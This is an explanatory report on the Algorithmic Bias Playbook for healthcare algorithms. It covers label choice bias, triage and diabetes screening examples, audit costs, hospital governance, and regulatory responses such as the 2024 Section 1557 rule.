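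Some hospitals have already tried software with different targets. *AI-Based Triage Decision Support* (Levin, Steinhart and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool, used in three emergency departments, that predicts hospital admission, emergency surgery, and death or intensive care. It recommends an ESI-style level, which the nurse can overrule. After the tool was introduced, the share of visits in the two least urgent levels rose from 24% to 35%, and the median stay fell from 311 to 292 minutes. Several of the researchers work for Danaher, a diagnostics company. Their economic evaluation doesn't report missed cases by race, which a hospital following the playbook would check, especially when software moves so many people into less urgent levels. The new targets may carry some bias too, since doctors decide who is admitted or sent to intensive care.

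### Patients with no test result

Step 3B covers cases where an organization can't retrain on a better label because it lacks the data or a vendor won't allow it. The playbook suggests buying data from commercial suppliers, state claims databases or Medicare, or collecting more from patients. Purchased claims are a weak remedy for label choice bias because they mostly record care that someone billed for. New measurements are more promising, and the playbook gives an example involving diabetes.

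One of the authors' partners wanted to offer diet and exercise programs to patients with high blood sugar, as measured by HbA1c. The common approach is to train a model on all patients to predict who will have a high result. This approach treats patients without a result as not having a high one, even though some were never tested because they can't get to a doctor.

Let *X* be a patient's recorded data, *T* = 1 if the patient has had the test and *H* = 1 if the patient's blood sugar is high. The common approach in effect predicts

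P(*T* = 1, *H* = 1 | *X*) = P(*T* = 1 | *X*) × P(*H* = 1 | *X*, *T* = 1)

Suppose two patients each have a 40% chance of high blood sugar. One is from a group where 90% of people get tested, and the other is from a group where 30% do. The model scores the first patient at 36% and the second at 12%, so it ranks them by access to care.

The partner instead trained the model only on tested patients, which removes the first factor, and then used it to score everyone. The partner planned to send home test kits to the highest-risk patients who had never been tested. Obermeyer and colleagues report preliminary results suggesting that the model selected a disproportionate number of patients of color and people in lower-income neighborhoods. The playbook doesn't include results from the kits, so it doesn't show how many of the selected patients had diabetes.

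The method assumes that tested and untested patients with the same recorded data have the same risk:

P(*H* = 1 | *X*, *T* = 0) = P(*H* = 1 | *X*, *T* = 1)

This could fail in either direction. Doctors may order the test because of something they notice but don't record, such as a patient's thirst or family history. Tested patients would then be sicker than untested patients with similar records, and the model would overestimate risk in the untested. But people who rarely see a doctor may have gone years without treatment, and the model would then underestimate their risk.

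The partner can use the kits to check this directly. If the model gives a batch of untested patients an average risk of 40%, about 40% of them should have high results. But sending kits only to people with high scores won't reveal who was wrongly scored as low-risk. People who seldom see a doctor have little in their medical records, and a sparse record can resemble a healthy person's. The patients the project is most meant to find may therefore be the least likely to get a kit. Sending some kits to a random sample of untested patients, whatever their scores, would help. The partner would also need to follow up with people who don't return their kits, since they may differ from those who do.

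The Booth center has since worked on a similar problem. According to Chicago Booth's *Ethical AI in Healthcare*, the center's researcher Anna Zink helped California's health care department with an algorithm to identify high-risk members of Medicaid, the public insurance program for people on low incomes. The data are thinnest for the people who use the least care, a problem some of Zink's colleagues call "silent missingness".

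### The rest of the screening table

Besides the care-management algorithm and the ESI, the playbook's table of suspect algorithms lists four others.

| Algorithm and use | Ideal target | Actual target | Why the authors expect bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6-Clicks mobility score, for deciding where patients go after a hospital stay | Inability to live at home without help | Physical measures of mobility and daily activities | The same limitation has a larger effect on people without income |
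| Missed-appointment prediction, for clinic scheduling | Voluntary missed appointments | Any missed appointment | Barriers to access are unequal |
| Prediction of new disease, for preventive care | Onset of a disease such as heart or kidney failure | A billing code for the disease | Coding varies with the doctor, the hospital's billing and insurance |
| Kellgren-Lawrence grade, for knee X-rays | Severity of knee osteoarthritis | Severity that a radiologist sees | Radiologists miss causes of pain that affect underserved groups |

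The knee X-ray row has the most direct test, a 2021 study by Emma Pierson and colleagues, including Mullainathan and Obermeyer. Black patients report more knee pain than other patients whose X-rays get the same grade. The extra pain may come from outside the knee, for instance from stress, or the grade may miss something in the knee. Researchers already had reason to suspect the grade. In *Comparing image analysis approaches versus expert readers*, Minciullo, Parkes and colleagues (2018) describe the link between X-ray signs of osteoarthritis and pain as weak, and suggest that earlier analyses may have left out the most informative features.

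*Artificial intelligence and machine learning in pain research* describes how Pierson's team trained a neural network to predict patients' reported pain from their X-rays alone. The data came from a long-running study of people aged 45 to 79 who had knee osteoarthritis or were at high risk of it, with 2,877 people for training and 1,295 for validation. As measures of severity, radiologists' grades explained 9% of the racial gap in pain, while the network's predictions explained 43%. So a good part of the unexplained pain seems to have a source visible in the knee.

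This strongly supports the doubts about the grade in the playbook, and it is a rare case in which patients' own reports supplied the better label. It doesn't show that patients would do better if surgeons used the network's score. More than half of the gap also remained unexplained.

For the other three rows, the playbook gives a reason to expect bias but doesn't measure it, and a new label isn't always the obvious answer. The mobility score may measure movement well, but it doesn't account for whether a patient can afford help at home. A hospital that added income to the score might send more poor patients to nursing facilities, when paying for a home aide would suit them better.

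The missed-appointment row is debatable under the playbook's own principle that the target depends on the decision. A clinic needs to predict every absence, whatever the reason, if it wants to double-book slots, but only the involuntary ones if it wants to offer free rides. Predicting voluntary absences makes most sense if the clinic plans to penalize patients or give them lower priority. Even then, someone would have to ask patients why they didn't come, because attendance records don't include the reason.

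Billing codes raise the same problem as the missing blood tests, since a patient with no code for kidney failure may have healthy kidneys or may just be undiagnosed. Laboratory results could replace the code for patients who have been tested, and the diabetes method could extend the predictions to patients who haven't.

### When to stop using an algorithm

If the earlier steps don't reduce the bias "sufficiently", Obermeyer and colleagues advise the organization in Step 3C to consider suspending the algorithm until it finds a solution, or dropping it permanently. They leave each organization to define "sufficiently". By this step, the organization knows its ideal target and can look for a product that comes closer to predicting it.

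A single threshold wouldn't suit every case, because a gap in missed heart attacks matters more than the same gap in missed appointments. But having no threshold leaves a lot of room for judgment about when a gap is large enough to act on. At Kaiser Permanente, the raw difference in undertriage between Black and White patients was 0.9 percentage points, which sounds small but amounts to about 7,000 extra errors in Black patients' visits over five years. A hospital could cite the percentage-point gap to justify keeping the ESI, or the error count to justify dropping it.

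An organization would do better to decide before the audit how many additional missed cases or misallocated places it will tolerate. Otherwise it can pick a threshold that its algorithm already meets. A test of statistical significance can't replace that decision, because almost any difference is significant with five million visits, while a small clinic could have a large gap that never reaches significance.

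The playbook also doesn't cover what would replace a suspended algorithm. An emergency department that stopped using the ESI would still have to prioritize patients, probably by relying even more on nurses' judgment, which may be the source of much of the bias. A biased algorithm can be worth keeping for a while if the alternative is worse, and a hospital can only find that out by running the same audit on both.

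## Oversight inside organizations, and how health systems, regulators and researchers responded

An audit measures how an algorithm performs for one set of patients at one time. The results may no longer hold if a hospital later installs scanners that produce different images or starts using a model built for adults on children. The Algorithmic Bias Playbook therefore recommends, in Step 4, that organizations adopt written rules and appoint a permanent team so that the checks continue.

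Under these rules, anyone in the organization can report suspected bias without repercussions, and the organization decides beforehand how it will respond. Obermeyer and colleagues don't include patients in this reporting process, which is a gap because a patient who waits too long in an emergency department may notice a problem that the staff miss.

The playbook also recommends keeping a record for each algorithm, similar to the datasheet that comes with an electronic component, a comparison drawn from the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues. The record gives the ideal target, the actual target and the assessed risk of bias. It describes the training data and how the people in them differ from the patients the organization now serves. It also reports performance against both targets, overall and for underserved groups. A record without the ideal target would have shown no problem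 with the care-management algorithm, since it predicted cost well. The playbook suggests keeping all this in extra columns of the inventory.

The playbook recommends auditing on a schedule, in response to set triggers, or both. It doesn't specify how often scheduled audits should happen. Its examples of triggers are a change in the underlying data and a move to a new site or a different kind of patient. A vendor's update to a model is an obvious trigger to add.

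The permanent team has four tasks: responding to concerns, making sure that model developers document their decisions, keeping the inventory current, and deciding when to audit. An outside group can conduct or supervise the audits, which reduces the team's work and makes the organization more accountable. But the playbook doesn't recommend publishing the results, so patients would have to trust an auditor whom the hospital chose and paid.

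### Certification, investigation and discrimination law

The playbook ends with a page of advice for accreditors and regulators. Accreditors could certify organizations that prove they have listed their algorithms, screened them for bias and reduced any they found, and that follow practices like those in Step 4. The playbook advises investigators to begin with the list of algorithms, because a company has to know which algorithms it uses before anyone can hold it accountable. They can then use the table of ideal and actual targets to decide which algorithms to examine first.

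Obermeyer explained the reasoning behind this in a talk covered in Healthcare Innovation's *Why Are Biases Prevalent in Algorithms* (2021). A regulator can judge a toaster oven by whether it explodes, without studying how it works. Obermeyer argued that a regulator can likewise compare an algorithm's scores with patients' health needs, group by group, without looking inside the algorithm.

Under the playbook, each organization decides for itself when it has reduced bias "sufficiently", so a hospital could earn a certificate for completing the steps while still tolerating a large gap. An accreditor would have to set its own limit on the gap.

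The advice to investigators also gives organizations a reason to keep fewer records. An inventory that rates an algorithm as high-risk can help a hospital fix it, but could become evidence against the hospital if it does nothing. Some lawyers would probably advise their clients to write less down. Regulators could reduce this problem by counting a prompt audit and repair in the organization's favor.

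Obermeyer and colleagues take the playbook's legal parallel, the prison hiring case *Dothard v. Rawlinson*, from a 2020 paper by Robert Bartlett and colleagues on algorithms and civil rights law. They describe their diagnostic graph as very similar to that paper's statistical test, since both measure how the proxy and the true quantity differ by group. The case helps explain why a neutral-looking proxy can be discriminatory even if nobody chose it in order to discriminate.

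The comparison is weaker for remedies. The prison system could have tested applicants' strength, but a health system has no direct test of a patient's need for extra care. Even the number of chronic conditions is a proxy. A hospital could more realistically show that it compared the available proxies and chose the least biased one, and the playbook's documentation would help it show this. *Dothard* was also an employment case, so it doesn't settle what the law requires of a hospital.

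### Passing the advice on and putting it to use

The playbook got attention quickly. The health news outlet STAT covered it on June 21, 2021, in Casey Ross's article *‘Nobody is catching it’*, whose title quotes Obermeyer. Trade publications followed, with some mistakes. Medical Device Network reported that the share of Black people enrolled in care-management programs "leapt from 18% to 47%", but those figures come from the simulation in the *Science* study, not from actual enrollment.

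Short summaries also changed the advice. The third step in Becker's Hospital Review's *UChicago releases playbook to eliminate AI bias in healthcare* is to suspend biased algorithms until someone can improve them, whereas the playbook recommends trying to retrain them first. The American Hospital Association's *4 Steps to Mitigate Algorithmic Bias* keeps the distinction between ideal and actual targets. But its first suggestion for repairing an algorithm is "retraining it with more data", which wouldn't help an algorithm that predicts the wrong target.

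Insurers looked at similar problems. Fierce Healthcare's *Health insurers may be using biased machine learning models* describes an analysis in *Health Affairs* by researchers from Independence Blue Cross, MIT and the University of California, Berkeley. The playbook thanks "Independence Blue Shield", which is probably the same insurer. The Fierce Healthcare article doesn't mention the playbook, so it isn't evidence of the playbook's influence.

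The insurers' analysis raises a problem that an inventory or audit of existing algorithms can't reveal. Companies are less likely to build models for diseases that affect few people or lack an easily scaled treatment, so patients with those diseases may miss out on help.

One of its recommended checks conflicts with the playbook. The researchers suggest that each group's rates of outreach and enrollment in care management match that group's share of the population. If Black members are sicker on average, a program that passed this check would give them too few places by the playbook's standard, which is that people with equal scores should have equal need.

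None of this shows that a hospital used the playbook. In 2021 Chicago Booth promised that its conference would feature stories from organizations that had used it. The school's page on the April 2022 event lists case studies from Duke AI Health, Oak Street Health and ideas42, where one of the playbook's authors worked. According to the page, the three organizations had tried out "example policy frameworks for responsible AI", but it doesn't identify the playbook as one of those frameworks or give any results.

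*Strategies for mitigating artificial intelligence bias in healthcare* (Gadhoumi, Senior and colleagues, 2026) describes Duke's own oversight system. A model first has to perform well on past records. It then runs on live data without showing its results to clinicians, and after that a small group of users tries it. Only then does Duke release it more widely and monitor it for changes in performance. The playbook concentrates on algorithms already in use, so a hospital could sensibly combine the two.

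The best evidence that the playbook has been used comes from its authors' own partnerships, such as the work on emergency triage and diabetes. In the talk that Healthcare Innovation covered, Obermeyer mentioned applying the approach with several state attorneys general, but he didn't name the states or give results.

### The work an audit takes

In *Considerations in the reliability and fairness audits of predictive models*, a Stanford team (Lu, Sattler and colleagues, 2022) tracked the time it spent auditing two models that predict whether a patient will die within about a year. Clinicians can use these predictions to decide which patients to talk to about their wishes for future care. Epic, a maker of health record software, supplied one model, and Stanford built the other. The team based its audit on published reporting guidelines, so the study shows what auditing involves in general but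 doesn't test the playbook's steps.

The audit took an average of 115 person-hours across three settings: primary care, hospital medicine and inpatient cancer care. Processing and analyzing the data took 48 hours. Asking clinicians for their judgments and running an incentive program that rewarded them with chocolate took 24 hours each. The team estimated that a repeat would take about 75 hours, because much of the code was already written. At that rate, a hospital with 40 algorithms would need 3,000 hours, or about a year and a half of full-time work for one person. The audit was spread over 8 to 10 months, partly because the team had to wait for busy colleagues.

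The team didn't want to wait to see which patients died, so it asked clinicians whether they would be surprised if a patient died within one year, or within two years in primary care. If a clinician answered "no", the team counted the patient as high-risk.

By this measure, the Epic model identified 27% of high-risk patients in inpatient cancer care. Among Hispanic or Latino patients whose race was recorded as "Other", it identified 2 of 22, and none of the 13 men. Lu and colleagues couldn't tell whether the model had underestimated these patients' risk or the clinicians had overestimated it. In earlier studies, clinicians' answers to the one-year question or a six-month version had identified between 12% and 93% of the patients who went on to die.

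The audit found a large gap but couldn't establish its cause, because the team had checked one uncertain prediction against another. Comparing the predictions with deaths over the following year would be a better test, and a hospital could add this to the audit later with little effort. Several other apparent differences between groups were based on fewer than ten patients, so the researchers treated them as inconclusive.

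All ten decision-makers the team surveyed said a model's performance by subgroup would affect whether they used it. Eight named poor demographic data as a barrier to routine audits, and five named lack of access to data. Hospitals may need to fix their records of race and ethnicity before they can learn much from Step 2.

### Bias in hospital governance

Stanford has more data scientists than most hospitals. *Equity and AI Governance at Academic Medical Centers* (2024) covers a broader group, using interviews with 17 people at 13 centers between October 2022 and January 2023. The interviewers left questions about inequity until the end to see whether anyone would raise it first. People at nine centers mentioned bias or equity at some point, but only four centers treated it as a priority in governing their models. Even at those four, the commitment usually depended on one person's interest.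 That is a good reason to have a permanent team, since the work may otherwise stop when that person leaves.

One participant had considered a model that predicts missed appointments, which the playbook also lists in its table of suspect algorithms. If a clinic double-books the patients most likely to be absent, those who do come will often be people who use wheelchairs or lack transport, and they will have to wait. A more accurate prediction wouldn't solve this, because the harm comes from what the clinic does with the score. An audit should therefore examine how the clinic uses the score as well as the score itself.

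Participants commonly worried about money. One center was relying on half of a statistician's time and the time of two colleagues. Participants thought smaller hospitals used whatever their vendors supplied. "They're not doing anything because they just can't," one said of a community hospital. These thirteen academic centers can't be used to estimate a national rate, and practice may have changed since early 2023. But if these comparatively rich institutions struggled, a small hospital would probably need outside help to complete all four steps.

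Research offers hospitals little guidance on which approach to choose. *Mitigating Racial And Ethnic Bias And Advancing Health Equity In Clinical Algorithms* (Cary, Zink and colleagues, 2023) reviewed 109 articles, including 16 that proposed frameworks for dealing with bias. Only three of the 16 had tested their frameworks in real clinical settings. The reviewers, who included Obermeyer, found no prospective studies and no consensus on best practice. They also excluded rule-based algorithms, so their findings may not apply to tools such as the Emergency Severity Index.

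Gadhoumi and colleagues later examined 35 studies from the same body of research, published up to November 2022, and 85% of them reported reducing bias. But all 35 used past records, and none tested its strategy in a real clinical setting. The high success rate is therefore weak evidence that patients would benefit, especially since researchers are more likely to publish a technique that works. Only three studies changed the outcome that the model predicts, which is the playbook's preferred remedy, and Obermeyer and Emma Pierson led two of those.

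### Influence on policy

The playbook most clearly influenced a set of principles commissioned by two US agencies, the National Institute on Minority Health and Health Disparities and the Agency for Healthcare Research and Quality. Chin, Afsar-Manesh and colleagues published them in December 2023 as *Guiding Principles to Address the Impact of Algorithm Bias*. Citing the playbook, they defined an algorithm as unbiased if patients with the same score have the same basic needs. They also cited it on choosing the right problem and on oversight. They recommended inventories of algorithms and regular local checks, and wanted accreditors to require monitoring for fairness.

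Chin and colleagues go further than the playbook on patients' rights. They want hospitals to tell patients when an algorithm affects their care and how well it works for people like them, and they call for redress for people harmed by a biased algorithm. They are less consistent about what fairness means. They adopt the playbook's definition but also suggest measuring whether an algorithm selects the same proportion of each group, which it shouldn't do if one group is sicker. They acknowledge that definitions of fairness can conflict, but leave the choice to whoever applies the principles. The document is advisory and doesn't represent the agencies' official position.

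The Federal Trade Commission, which enforces consumer protection law, has a copy of the playbook on its website, though this does not necessarily mean the agency endorses it.

California began an investigation as the playbook recommends, by asking which algorithms hospitals used. In August 2022 the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, wrote to 30 hospital chief executives. According to Mintz's *California Attorney General Probes Bias in Health Care Algorithms* (2022), he asked for a list of the tools they used in clinical decisions, population health, operations and payment. The California Hospital Association called the request the first step of the inquiry and said it covered commercial products. The playbook's inventory is broader because it also includes tools that a hospital builds itself. Most investigators would start with a list, so the similarity doesn't show that Bonta was following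 the playbook.

A federal rule now requires some of this work. Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act prohibits discrimination by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability in health programs that receive federal money. In 2024 the US Department of Health and Human Services applied it explicitly to tools that support decisions about patient care. Crowell & Moring's *HHS Applies Discrimination Prohibitions* explains that the rule covers not only software but also triage flowcharts, which would include the ESI. The rule applies only to clinical decisions, so it probably doesn't cover a model that a clinic uses only for scheduling.

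The rule and the playbook differ most on where to look for bias. The rule requires health organizations to make reasonable efforts to identify tools whose inputs measure race or another protected trait, and then to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools. The care-management algorithm didn't use race, so a hospital could meet the duty to identify tools without listing that algorithm. The general ban on discrimination would still apply, but the hospital would have less reason to look for the problem. Checking inputs is easier, but it can miss the kind of bias that Obermeyer and colleagues consider most common.

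Organizations had to comply by May 1, 2025. By then, the American College of Radiology was warning that enforcement had become less certain, because the department had changed its priorities, reorganized and removed guidance from its website. In October 2025 a federal court in Mississippi struck down parts of the 2024 rule that concerned gender identity. The ruling did not strike down the section on decision tools, and a June notice in the Federal Register (2026) confirmed that the remaining provisions were still in force.

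Another federal proposal would make it harder to complete the documentation the playbook recommends. To get federal certification, developers of health software have had to supply "model cards", which describe how they built and tested their AI. The California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes Trump Administration’s Proposed Slashing of Healthcare AI Transparency* (2026) objects to the proposal, which would drop this requirement. Without the cards, a hospital that buys a model would again depend on the vendor's willingness to answer questions about its training data.

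The National Committee for Quality Assurance (NCQA), which accredits health plans, has at least partly addressed the playbook's main example. It expects plans to sort their members by need or risk every year. Under the standards set out in California DHCS's *NCQA Population Health Management Requirements*, plans can't use a method based only on cost information. The document is undated and doesn't cite the playbook, and the standard may be older than the playbook. The standard also falls well short of the certification that Obermeyer and colleagues proposed. A plan could apparently meet it by combining cost with age, without checking whether Black members had to be sicker to get the same help.
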